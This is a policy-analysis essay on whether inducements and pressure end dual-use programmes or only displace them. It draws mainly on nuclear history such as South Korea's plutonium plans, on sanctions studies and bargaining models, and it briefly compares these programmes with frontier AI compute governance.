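# Do inducements and pressure stop a dual-use programme, or only displace it?

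## What it means to stop or to displace a dual-use programme

A dual-use programme is organised work on a technology with both civilian and military uses, such as producing nuclear fuel or training the most capable AI systems. Governments that object to such a programme can offer inducements (rewards for giving it up) or apply pressure (penalties for continuing). It is often hard to tell whether the work then ends or merely moves, as in South Korea. In January 1976, under American threats to the financing of its power reactors, Park Chung-hee's government cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) counts the American campaign as a success. But *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011), drawing on a 1978 CIA assessment, describes related work that continued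 after Park suspended the weapons programme itself in December 1976.

### Reprocessing and enrichment

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is obtaining fissile material, the plutonium or uranium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Each has its own production route, and both routes also serve power stations.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common kind of uranium, absorbs neutrons. It stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until operators separate it by reprocessing. They chop up the fuel rods, dissolve them in nitric acid and extract the plutonium and uranium with an organic solvent. The Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) gives the civilian case for doing this, which is that both metals can be reused as reactor fuel and the remaining waste needs less long-term isolation.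 The same plutonium can also be used in a warhead. Used fuel from an ordinary power reactor is about 1% plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms as enough for a first bomb. On those figures, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) estimates that a small plant handling 50 tonnes of fuel a year could separate enough plutonium for a bomb in about a week.

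Enrichment starts from fresh uranium. Only 0.71% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that fissions readily; most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapons designers want about 90%. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly and produces little of it, so engineers connect many in a cascade, in series to raise the concentration and in parallel to raise the output.

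It would be natural to suppose that a plant making 4% fuel is a long way from making 90% bomb material. It isn't, and the reason is arithmetical. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the standard measure of a plant's effort, called separative work:

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. If a plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% in the waste, enriching to 4% takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. Most of the work comes early because that is when there is the most uranium-238 to remove. An operator can therefore feed reactor-grade product back through the same machines and begin making weapons-usable uranium within days. Wood and colleagues add that a plant sized to fuel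 a single commercial reactor could supply dozens of weapons a year.

High cost is not good evidence that an enrichment plant is meant for weapons. By one calculation, even if a country enriched uranium at three times the market price, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more. A government can defend the extra cost as insurance against a cut-off of foreign fuel, and may do so sincerely.

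A government can hide a centrifuge plant more easily than a reactor. A reactor has a recognisable shape, gives off heat that satellites can detect, and needs regular shipments of fuel. The reprocessing plant beside it may be easier to hide. Schoeppner cites a design study for a crude one, improvised inside an existing factory with tanks from the wine, dairy or oil industries, which a state could in theory build in four to six months. Such a plant still needs irradiated fuel, though, so its owner must either divert fuel that the IAEA is counting or run a secret reactor. A centrifuge plant needs no reactor. It draws about 160 watts per square metre, roughly what a catering business uses, compared with 10,000 for the older gaseous-diffusion plants. Its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out. Wood and colleagues estimate that the leakage could be detected only within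 a few kilometres, which helps only those who already know where to look.

### Why people compare AI training with these

A frontier AI training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. The developer passes enormous quantities of data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, gradually adjusting the numbers (the "weights") that determine how the model behaves. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses "frontier" only for general-purpose models that are trained with more computing power than any earlier model and that may threaten national security.

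The comparison between AI and uranium enrichment rests mainly on hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens a chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium because each does a small part of the job, and a serious effort needs a great many. The machines are also hard to make. Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control, compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

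Enriched uranium has few uses and a capable AI model has very many, so possessing a model reveals less about its owner's intentions. If a developer publishes the weights, a person with moderate skill can use the model without any of the chips that produced it, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges. A government can also confirm that uranium has left a country more easily than it can confirm that no copies of a model remain there. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and concluded that such differences are part of what makes the comparison useful, because they show which nuclear policies are unlikely to transfer.

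### The instruments

Inducements come as trade, technology, aid and security guarantees. After Iran suspended enrichment in 2003, for instance, negotiators offered it a package that included assured fuel supplies and reactor technology. For AI, the obvious inducement is hardware, and Belfield proposes access to advanced chips as the reward for accepting inspection.

Pressure includes sanctions, supplier denial (exporting states refuse to sell the equipment, material or knowledge), threats to an alliance, and military force, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Of these, governments have carried supplier denial over to AI most directly, through export controls on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes these controls as what "non-proliferation" typically means in AI.

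In practice, governments use inducements and pressure together. In a 1975 memorandum to Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, two White House aides, Jan Lodal and David Elliott, outlined a message to Seoul that would both put a pending reactor loan in doubt and offer American support. The loan itself had been an inducement, but it became a form of pressure once there was a threat to withhold it. A government that gives way to such a message is responding to both the offer and the threat, which makes it hard to tell whether rewards or threats are effective.

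### Seven outcomes and one test

"Stopped" can cover several quite different states of affairs.

| Outcome | What happens to the work | What outsiders may see |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | The organisers disband the teams and nobody resumes | Empty buildings, staff in unrelated jobs |
| Paused | Activity stops, but teams and equipment stay together | An idle site with people still on the payroll |
| Kept at a lower level | Activity continues below some limit | Fewer machines, lower enrichment, smaller models |
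| Renamed | The same teams carry on under another title | A new institute with familiar staff |
| Hidden | Activity continues at undeclared sites | Often nothing |
| Moved to another technical route | The organisers swap one method for another, such as centrifuges for reprocessing | A closed plant and a change in purchases |
| Moved abroad | A partner state, subsidiary or foreign facility takes over | Shipments, travel, leases |

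From here on, displacement means the last four rows: continuation of the same effort in secret, under another name, by another technical route or in another place. A pause or reduction is a roll-back, a real loss of capability that falls short of ending the programme. More than one row can apply at once, since a government might shrink a programme and rename what is left. Displacement does not require a secret facility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays the concern that developers could split a training run among several cloud providers so that no single provider sees anything reportable, much as people split bank transfers to stay under a reporting threshold.

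A programme has been displaced rather than stopped if its people, money, material and purpose reappeared elsewhere instead of dispersing. The people are the scientists, engineers and buyers who knew how to do the work. The money is the budget, including budgets in other ministries or subsidiaries. The material covers fissile material and equipment, and for AI, the chips and model weights. The purpose is the use the organisers intended.

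Purpose matters most and is the hardest to establish. Nuclear chemists who lose a weapons project will probably find jobs in the power industry, and if that alone counted as displacement, no programme in a country with reactors could ever end. Their move counts as displacement if they arrive as a group, with their old budget and a reason to keep their old skills fresh. Material is easier to follow. Most of Libya's centrifuge equipment went to the United States, where inspectors could count it and Libya could not get it back. But a determined state can replace material. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. If he is right, taking away the machines delays a programme, and what happens after that depends on its people and purpose.

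Two further terms describe positions between having a weapons programme and not having one. Latency is the ability to build a weapon quickly without having built one. Burr notes that American officials used to call it "nuclear pregnancy". Hedging is the policy of deliberately keeping that ability without deciding to build a weapon. A country can have latency just because it has a large nuclear industry, so an inventory of its equipment cannot establish that it is hedging. That requires evidence of intent, such as the belief, which the CIA attributed to South Korean researchers in 1978, that some work should continue "to keep Seoul's nuclear option open". Latency can also be useful without a weapon. According to an article from the Pulitzer Center, a South Korean reprocessing programme could act as an implicit deterrent to the country's neighbours.

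### Four views of what usually happens

One view is that combining rewards with pressure works, because a government that depends on foreign loans, reactors or troops will give up a programme if it would lose more than it gained by continuing.

The opposing view is that the same packages of inducements and pressure penalise getting caught more than they penalise continuing, so a government that still wants the capability will hide its work better.

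Others think domestic politics and security needs decide the outcome, and that outsiders have little influence. Lodal and Elliott raised this possibility in 1975, writing in a passage that Burr quotes that even if Washington stopped the French sale, "the basic incentives for ROK [South Korean] nuclear weapons development will remain". Kemp partly agrees. He wants policy to concentrate on motives because he doubts that technology controls can hold, but this assumes that outsiders can affect motives.

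Another view is that programmes settle at latency, which outsiders can manage but not end. South Korea again offers some support. In 2015, nearly four decades after the cancellation, Seoul was still seeking enrichment and reprocessing capabilities. *S. Korea, US strike new civil nuclear deal* (2015) reports that the new agreement with Washington stopped short of allowing it to start reprocessing.

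These positions lead to different expectations about when a programme stops and how far it has got by then. If packages work, teams should scatter soon after a deal and stay scattered for as long as both sides keep it. If packages drive work underground, purchasing should resume through new front organisations. If programmes depend on security needs, they should end when a threat recedes or a government falls, whether or not anyone made an offer. If programmes usually stop at latency, many states should halt at a similar distance from a weapon and stay there even as policy abroad changes. One country's history will often fit two of these patterns, which is a reason to compare many countries.

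### Why success is hard to observe

An undetected programme looks the same as one that has ended. Iran worked on centrifuges for about fifteen years before an outside group exposed the work in August 2002. A list of nuclear programmes compiled from public evidence in 2001 could reasonably have left out Iranian enrichment.

Better detection would help, but physics limits it. When a reprocessing plant cuts open used fuel, it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is difficult to capture. Schoeppner calculated that detecting significant activity with 90% certainty across 10 million square kilometres, about the area of China or the United States, would take around 50 air samples a day at random locations. The same sampling would have only about an even chance of detecting a small plant that makes one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year, because decades of reprocessing elsewhere have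 left the same gas throughout the atmosphere. Centrifuge plants release no krypton-85 because they handle no used fuel. According to *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, no state or agency had yet deployed a robust system for detecting secret nuclear work from environmental traces.

When inspectors find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find a hidden plant if one existed. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all programmes that announce an end continue in secret, and that a search has a 50% chance of finding a hidden plant. If the search finds nothing, there is still a one-in-three probability that a hidden plant exists. With a 90% detection rate, that probability falls to one in eleven.

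Selection effects bias the evidence in both directions. Undiscovered programmes make inducements and pressure look more effective than they are, but when a state never starts a programme because it fears the consequences, the success goes unrecorded and they look less effective. Observers can also see displacement where there is none, since a civilian fuel laboratory staffed by former weapons scientists may do only civilian work.

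Archives can settle some of these questions, but slowly. The CIA assessment that Hayes and Moon draw on dates from June 1978 and became public only in 2005. A January 1975 American intelligence study of the same programme was still secret when Burr wrote in 2017. Park's records of his decisions may not exist.

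## What bargaining theory predicts

Because archives open slowly, much of the argument about inducements and pressure rests on models. These are simplified games between two governments, one that could build a bomb and one that can pay, threaten or attack it. A modeller has to state what each government wants and can see, and can then work out which deals should hold and which should end in cheating or war. A model cannot show what Park intended in 1976.

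### Paying a state not to build

The natural objection to paying for restraint is that a state can take the payment and build the bomb anyway. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of his book *Bargaining over the Bomb*, answers it with a game that repeats without end. In each round a "declining" state, the one that would lose influence if the other armed, offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. The "rising" state can settle for that, or it can spend money on weapons that would strengthen its hand later. There are three possible results:

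- If the declining state would really attack to stop the programme, the rising state anticipates this and doesn't build. It gets nothing for its restraint.
- If weapons cost more than the extra leverage is worth, the rising state doesn't build either, and again gets nothing.
- If building would pay and an attack isn't credible, the declining state offers concessions immediately and the rising state accepts them.

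Suppose a bomb would raise a state's yearly share of some disputed benefit from 30 to 50, and the weapons would cost it 5 a year. The state would do just as well with 45 and no weapons, and its rival would rather concede 45 than 50. The deal is possible because it avoids spending 5 on weapons. In theory it also lasts, because if the rival went back on the concession, the state would start to build and the saving would disappear.

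Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a political scientist's account of an early draft of the theory, adds that, oddly, a state hoping for payment is in the best position when it can afford a bomb but finds it unattractive. If it could build one at almost no cost, it would have so much bargaining power that its rival would lose interest in paying and might have a reason to attack.

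The payments continue because the state could still build. A government that shipped every machine abroad and scattered its engineers would end its programme completely, but it would also lose its means of making the other side pay. So if Spaniel is right about why deals hold, a successful deal should usually pause or reduce a programme and leave the state with some latency.

In *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, his book's opening chapter, Spaniel also estimates that more than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have done so, and he credits agreements with the difference. The ratio can't support so strong a conclusion, because two of his own three results end with no bomb and no payment. A count of non-nuclear states therefore includes countries that accepted a deal, countries that feared an attack and countries that thought the bomb was a waste of money.

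According to Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, the author's short teaching summary of his own work, anyone who wants to explain why states build bombs must explain why bargaining failed. Secrecy is an obvious possible reason, but Duck of Minerva notes that the draft left out secret building for simplicity, so we can't learn much about displacement from its model.

### A worked example with secrecy

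Suppose a government gains V from a secret programme and pays c to run it. Outsiders catch it with probability d, and it then loses the programme and suffers a penalty P. It complies if the reward for complying, R, is at least what it expects to get from cheating:

R ≥ (1 − d)V − dP − c

The numbers below are an illustration and describe no real country. The cost c is 10 throughout.

| Situation | V | P | d | Reward needed | Reward needed if a cheat collects it until caught |
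|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 0.3 | 42 | 140 |
| Better detection | 100 | 60 | 0.7 | none | none |
| Double the penalty | 100 | 120 | 0.3 | 24 | 80 |
| Double the penalty, and the threat raises V | 140 | 120 | 0.3 | 52 | 173 |

At the starting point, cheating is worth 70 − 18 − 10 = 42, so it takes a reward of 42 to secure compliance. Raising the detection rate to 0.7 makes the expected value of cheating negative, so no reward is needed. Any rate above about 0.56 has the same effect.

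The last column covers displacement, where a government signs a deal, moves the work to a hidden site and collects the reward until somebody finds out. The formula assumes that a cheating government gets no reward, so the term (1 − d)R must be added to the right-hand side, which raises the reward needed from 42 to 140. That is more than the programme itself is worth, and an outside government would have to fear the bomb a great deal to pay it. Generous rewards without good detection are therefore an expensive way to end a programme, and they may well help fund it instead.

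Doubling the penalty cuts the price from 42 to 24 if nothing else changes. But a threat to bomb or overthrow a government gives it a new reason to want a deterrent, so the threat that raises P may well raise V too. If V rises from 100 to 140, the price ends up at 52, higher than before the threat.

Under the same formula, increasing the penalty backfires if V rises by more than d/(1 − d) times the increase. With d at 0.3, adding 60 to the penalty backfires if V rises by more than about 26. With d at 0.7, V would have to rise by more than 140. Pressure is therefore most likely to backfire when detection is poor, because the state discounts a penalty it expects to escape but does not discount the danger.

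We need data to tell how much real threats raise V, and theorists disagree even about whether they raise or lower it. In Spaniel's first result, a credible threat of attack stops the programme without any concessions. I think theorists disagree mostly because they have different kinds of threat in mind.

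## What the statistical studies find

Most nuclear weapons programmes end. Rupal Mehta's dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*, found that since 1945 nearly three times as many states had stopped nuclear weapons activity as had kept their programmes. A government that applies pressure and waits will therefore usually see the programme end, even if the pressure had no effect. To isolate the effect of outside action, researchers have to ask whether programmes ended sooner, or started less often, where outsiders offered rewards or imposed penalties.

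### Sanctions and the states that never start

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller concluded that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way but had deterred other states from starting them. This, he argued, is why sanctions look so weak. He analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled his own list of American sanctions episodes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in more depth.

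The success rate against existing programmes comes from Nicholas Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) debate with him in *Roundtable XI-9*. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, reports three successes in 22 cases, or about 14%. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. But Fuhrmann also names four governments that gave way after sanctions (South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and, "at least temporarily", Iran), so the total seems to depend on whether a temporary halt counts as a success. One more success would raise the rate to 18%.

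Miller attributes this to a selection effect. Governments that rely on American trade, aid or troops and believe Washington would withdraw them never start a programme, so they never enter the data. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that have already accepted that loss. Fuhrmann compares this to judging whether speeding fines work, which requires counting the drivers who keep to the limit as well as those who get tickets.

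An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and 12 of them depend heavily on the United States. All 20 start programmes because none expects sanctions. When Washington imposes them, the 12 dependent governments and one other give up, a success rate of 65%. A generation later, 20 similar governments face the same choice, but this time they know about the penalty. The 12 dependent ones never start, and sanctions stop one of the eight that do, a success rate of 12.5%. Sanctions kept 13 governments from the bomb in each generation, and the measured rate fell only because the threat had become credible.

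The historical pattern looks similar. In the 1970s, Congress began passing laws that required penalties for states seeking nuclear weapons. According to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller, then a new faculty member, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple had done so since. In the doctoral thesis behind the article, Miller (2014) attributes most of this decline to the threat of sanctions. His theory also accounts for the exceptions. South Korea and Taiwan had started before the laws existed, so the threat caught them by surprise, while Iraq and Iran met much broader international sanctions than they had probably expected.

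The main difficulty is that a lot else changed in the same decade. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, and Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, calls the treaty regime's success surprising. In the mid-1970s, exporting states formed a group to restrict nuclear sales. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, adds that the Soviet Union was by then working with Washington to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's statistical marker for the years after 1976 may partly reflect the treaty's effect. Adding a second marker for the years after 1970 wouldn't help much, because the two periods are nearly the same.

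Miller answers some of these objections. When he included both NPT membership and dependence on the United States in one model, each reduced the chance that a state would pursue a bomb. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. Supplier controls applied to every country, so they can't easily explain why several countries have started programmes since the late 1970s but none firmly aligned with the United States has.

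That last argument is Miller's strongest, because it compares two groups of states over the same years. But his measure of dependence on the United States includes military aid and American troops stationed in the country, and a government that hosts those troops has less need of a bomb as well as more to lose by building one. So the finding may partly reflect the success of security guarantees, which are an inducement. Washington used guarantees and pressure together, and Miller's statistics can't separate their effects.

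Jayita Sarkar, a historian in the same debate, doubts that the threat was ever consistent. The Carter administration issued waivers so India could keep receiving reactor fuel, and during the Soviet war in Afghanistan Washington gave Pakistan military aid while overlooking its weapons work. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven, but argues that American policy was still much stricter than before 1964, when Washington rarely threatened anyone.

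If Miller is right, deterrence avoids the problem of displacement, since a programme that never started cannot be moved. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Miller gives two reasons: energy programmes attract monitoring that can expose weapons work, and they give the state more to lose from sanctions. This is decent evidence against the possibility that deterred states secretly continued to pursue weapons inside their power industries. It is weaker evidence against hedging, because a state can build up latency for decades without ever counting as a seeker of weapons.

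Miller has since become more pessimistic about the tool. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for a Washington think tank, he argues that a threat works only if the target believes that it will escape punishment by complying. By his account, Washington has repeatedly taught the opposite lesson:

- Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, and the sanctions stayed until the United States invaded in 2003.
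- Libya gave up its programme in exchange for sanctions relief and informal assurances, and eight years later Washington backed the air campaign that overthrew its government.
- Iran was complying with its 2015 agreement when the Trump administration withdrew and reimposed sanctions.

Miller's North Korean example is also a case of displacement. A 1994 agreement froze the country's plutonium programme for eight years. Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits, Miller writes, and North Korea then started a secret enrichment programme. A count of plutonium plants alone would have made the agreement look like a success. Miller wants Congress more involved in such deals so that later administrations find them harder to abandon. He also wants sanctions relief to arrive promptly, perhaps with export credits to encourage trade, and nuclear disputes to be settled separately from other quarrels,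 even if that means lifting some sanctions unrelated to weapons.

### Rewards offered under a threat

Mehta's 2019 book, *Delaying Doomsday*, makes the statistical case for using rewards and punishments together. She combines an analysis of many countries with studies of India, Iran and North Korea. She thinks negotiations go best in the "shadow of war", and concludes that states are most likely to give up a programme when the United States both offers benefits that let their leaders save face and threatens sanctions or worse if the work continues.

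A largely admiring review of *Delaying Doomsday* in Strategic Studies Quarterly raises two problems with the book's analysis. Mehta records sanctions only as present or absent, so a measure against a few individuals counts the same as one that cuts entire industries off from world trade. She also doesn't test whether threats of attack had made these states want a bomb in the first place, so her results can't settle whether real threats raise V, the value of the weapon in the worked example above.

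Coe asks when rewards fail. He treats them as the mirror image of sanctions, so a reward should work if it is large enough and the state will get it only by complying. On his reading, American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both governments expected to receive the benefits without complying. Miller partly agrees, saying that inducements mattered with Iran and that a stronger formal alliance might have worked with Pakistan.

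Andersson Sundén and Bekaj (2025), in *Sanctions alone may not stop nuclear proliferation*, criticise governments for using sanctions by default even though sanctions often achieve nothing, and suggest that well-designed inducements might do better. They may be right about existing programmes. But Miller's selection effect also predicts this poor record, and if a government dropped sanctions because of it, some of the states it had been deterring might become willing to start a programme.

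### Counting plants, year by year

A study that records only whether a programme ended will miss most of what happened during it. Mattiacci and Jones treat proliferation as reversible, and estimate the causes of pursuit, acquisition and reversal separately. They find that latency makes a state more likely both to pursue a bomb and to acquire one. This is a problem for the kind of bargain Spaniel describes, in which the state keeps some latency so that its rival has a reason to keep offering inducements, because the same latency would make it easier to restart the programme.

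Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach built the Nuclear Latency Dataset to track these intermediate changes. It covers 254 enrichment and reprocessing facilities in more than 30 countries between 1939 and 2012. It records when each facility was built and operated, and scores its size as 1 for a laboratory, 2 for a pilot plant and 3 for a commercial plant.

Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job* uses these scores to compare ten policies between 1945 and 2012. She adds up each weapons-seeking state's score for every year, so her unit is the country-year. A fall from the year before counts as roll-back and a rise counts as growth. Iran's score, for example, rises in the early 2000s, drops when the country freezes its programme in 2003, and rises again from 2005. She then checks which policies the state had faced in the previous year. The study is a working paper, and the Quincy Institute's profile *Ariel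 Petrovics* describes the wider research as a book project, so the study's numbers may well change.

Her raw rates look bad for pressure and good for cooperation:

| Policy in the previous year | Country-years with it | Roll-back with it | Roll-back without it | Growth with it | Growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 208 | 6.25% | 9.13% | 16.35% | 14.37% |
| Explicit military threat | 26 | 7.69% | 8.08% | 23.08% | 14.44% |
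| Military dispute | 706 | 8.64% | 6.45% | 16.15% | 10.48% |
| Civil nuclear agreement | 401 | 12.22% | 5.06% | 15.46% | 14.10% |
| Limited defence agreement | 234 | 13.68% | 6.25% | 14.10% | 14.86% |
| Foreign aid | 323 | 5.88% | 9.19% | 12.69% | 15.69% |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best and that pressure is likely to backfire because it makes a government feel less safe. In her view, a civil nuclear agreement provides electricity and signals friendly intentions, whereas one-off payments such as aid do little to reassure the government.

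Percentages make some of these gaps look bigger than they are. The 208 country-years under sanctions include 13 roll-backs and 34 expansions, compared with the 19 and 30 expected at the rates for unsanctioned years. The apparent harm from sanctions is therefore about six fewer roll-backs and four more expansions over more than six decades. The 23% for military threats is six expansions out of 26, when about four would have been normal. The result for civil agreements is better supported, with 49 roll-backs compared with about 20 expected at the rate without agreements.

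Petrovics also runs a regression, which estimates each policy's association with the outcome while holding constant the other policies, the period and the state's recent behaviour. The next table converts her coefficients into odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds double. The brackets give the range of values compatible with the data at the usual 95% level.

| Policy | Odds of growth | Odds of roll-back |
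|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 1.1 (0.5 to 2.2) | 1.3 (0.6 to 3.0) |
| Explicit military threat | 2.2 (0.9 to 5.9) | 1.3 (0.2 to 9.7) |
| Military dispute | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.3) | 2.8 (1.4 to 5.5) |
| Civil nuclear agreement | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.1) | 1.8 (1.1 to 2.8) |
| Limited defence agreement | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.5) | 1.8 (0.7 to 4.5) |
| Foreign aid | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.7) | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.9) |

These results don't support the claim that sanctions make programmes grow. The coefficient for growth is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.36, so sanctions could have halved the odds of growth or doubled them. Sanctioned states had fewer roll-backs in the raw data, but slightly higher odds of one after the adjustments. Petrovics describes civil agreements as free of the risk of growth, although their estimate for growth is slightly higher than the one for sanctions and neither is distinguishable from no effect.

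Military disputes have the largest association with roll-back of any policy in the table. They are also associated with growth, which Petrovics takes to mean that force has volatile effects. But states that get into many disputes may simply be large military powers with many plants to open and close. Roughly three-quarters of the country-years involve a dispute, so the category is far too broad to show the effects of air strikes on nuclear plants. David Allison and Tyler Bowen examine such attacks separately in a chapter of *Atomic Backfires*, edited by Herzog, Arceneaux and Petrovics.

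Her appendix gives some support to this. One version of the model uses fixed effects, so it compares each state only with itself, in years with and without a policy. The coefficient linking disputes to roll-back then falls from 1.03 to about 0.1. For civil agreements it falls less, from 0.59 to 0.42, but it is no longer statistically significant, and neither is any estimate for sanctions. Petrovics objects that splitting the data by country leaves too few observations and that it is implausible for no policy to matter. Her concern about the small numbers is fair, but comparing a state with itself comes closer to answering the policymaker's question of whether this government will behave differently if it gets an offer. In another version, which she considers less suitable, civil agreements are associated with significantly more growth as well as more roll-back.

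Many of the roll-backs counted above may come from established nuclear powers. Across the wider set of 38 states in the appendix, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China account for 58 of the 103 years with a roll-back, and the other 33 states account for 45. The raw rates above include 77, so if both tables count the same events, at least 32 of those must have come from the five established powers. It is hard to believe that the United States closed its old plants in response to foreign inducements. Several of the five also sell reactors and sign civil agreements as suppliers, so some of the link between agreements and roll-back may come from states that nobody was trying to disarm.

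The association between civil agreements and roll-back is still the paper's best evidence for inducements, though the timing leaves some doubt. Petrovics looks at each policy a year before the outcome, to make sure that the change in the programme didn't come first. But a government can decide to give up a plant, sign an agreement that rewards the decision, and close the plant the year after. The agreement would then come before the closure without having caused it.

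She applies her estimates to Iran in 2005 and finds that a cooperative package of a security assurance, a civil agreement and closer diplomatic ties would have raised the odds of roll-back by more than 40%. Her corresponding figure for North Korea is 25%. The estimates for two of the package's three parts are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The average chance of roll-back in any year is about 8%, so 40% higher odds would raise it only to about 11%.

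The working paper does not settle whether it matters who makes the offer. According to a summary of her talk on the same research at CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, cooperation works best when it comes from a rival superpower, and pressure from a superpower risks pushing the programme forward. That fits her theory, since a promise of peace is worth most from the state you fear. The comparison also divides a small number of roll-backs into even smaller groups.

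### What the data leave out

The Nuclear Latency Dataset can include only plants that somebody has found, so a government that moves its centrifuges from a declared plant to a secret tunnel appears in it as a roll-back. The dataset probably misses more secret growth under sanctions than under civil agreements, because civil agreements often come with inspections and a sanctioned state has less reason to let inspectors in. This would make sanctions look better than they are. Petrovics may be right about sanctions even though her regression doesn't show it.

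The dataset also covers only enrichment and reprocessing plants, which are one part of a weapons programme, and contains nothing about the people, the money or the purpose. The score wouldn't change if a government disbanded its warhead designers while its centrifuges kept running, but it would fall if the government closed a pilot plant and moved the designers to a new institute.

All of these studies rest on few cases, so their findings are fragile. Three successes in 22 cases are too few to divide much further by period, type of sanction or type of government. One unusual country can also contradict a general theory. Elizabeth Saunders, introducing the debate on Miller's book, notes that he and Vipin Narang have written about how North Korea's success in getting the bomb did not fit most theories of international relations.

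The most serious bias arises because governments choose their policies to suit the case, using the strongest measures on the hardest ones. Suppose the yearly chance of roll-back without sanctions is 12% in easy cases and 3% in hard ones. Suppose also that sanctions double the chance, but governments impose them only on hard cases, where it rises to 6%. If 70% of the unsanctioned cases are easy, a researcher would find roll-back in 6% of sanctioned years and 9.3% of the others, and could easily conclude that sanctions do harm. The real raw figures are very close to these, at 6.25% and 9.13%. A regression corrects for this bias only if it includes whatever made the hard cases hard, and no dataset includes a leader's determination to have a bomb.

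The effect of any one tool is also hard to measure because governments often combine rewards with pressure. Bell et al. (2023) list the tools that the United States has used, including alliances, arms transfers, sanctions, civil nuclear exports, sabotage, threats of preventive war and straightforward deals. If sanctions usually come with sabotage, and civil nuclear agreements with an alliance, their effects would be hard to separate even in a much larger sample.

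In her review of Miller's book, Julia Macdonald points out that he mostly infers what governments believed from what they did. Her example is Taiwan, which continued its weapons work despite early American threats. The data don't show whether its leaders thought Washington was bluffing, believed the threats but feared that Washington would abandon them anyway, or believed the threats but expected to keep the work hidden.

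## Declassified records on allies: South Korea, Taiwan, West Germany and Japan

When a government gives way to a threat, its officials sometimes explain why to one another or to a foreign ambassador, and the surviving notes contain reasons that statistics can't supply. Many such records exist for four allies that depended on Washington for protection, and South Korea's are probably the most useful. Most of the records are American, though, and those contain only what American officials learned or guessed.

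### South Korea's plutonium plant

Park Chung-hee doubted American protection before he planned a bomb. In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. Burr, drawing on the historian Se Young Jang, treats this decision as a major cause of Park's nuclear weapons effort. According to Hayes and Moon, one physicist, helped by an explosives technician, had been working on a weapon design since 1972 at the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), the military's research body. In December 1974 Park authorised a larger effort, which became part of Project 890. Three separate teams in that project worked on missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads.

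The bomb team had about fifty scientists and technicians, and CIA analysts wrote in a June 1978 assessment that it "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence". The missile team was five times as large by mid-1976.

American officials disagreed about what Park wanted. In November 1974, Kissinger's aides reported that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. By 1978 the CIA had concluded that he had decided only to acquire the ability to build them, as a "precautionary measure carrying a tolerable level of risk". If the CIA was right, Project 890 was an early case of hedging, but the analysts reached this view after Park had suspended the project.

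Either aim required plutonium. In January 1972 Seoul approached American and Japanese companies for reprocessing technology, but American opposition ended that effort. By May Seoul was talking to France. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, trace the French deal from a memorandum in October 1974 to a contract with the engineering firm SGN in April 1975. Seoul also wanted a Belgian plant for making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, and a Canadian research reactor of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. Canada dropped the reactor after that test, and the Belgian plan also collapsed.

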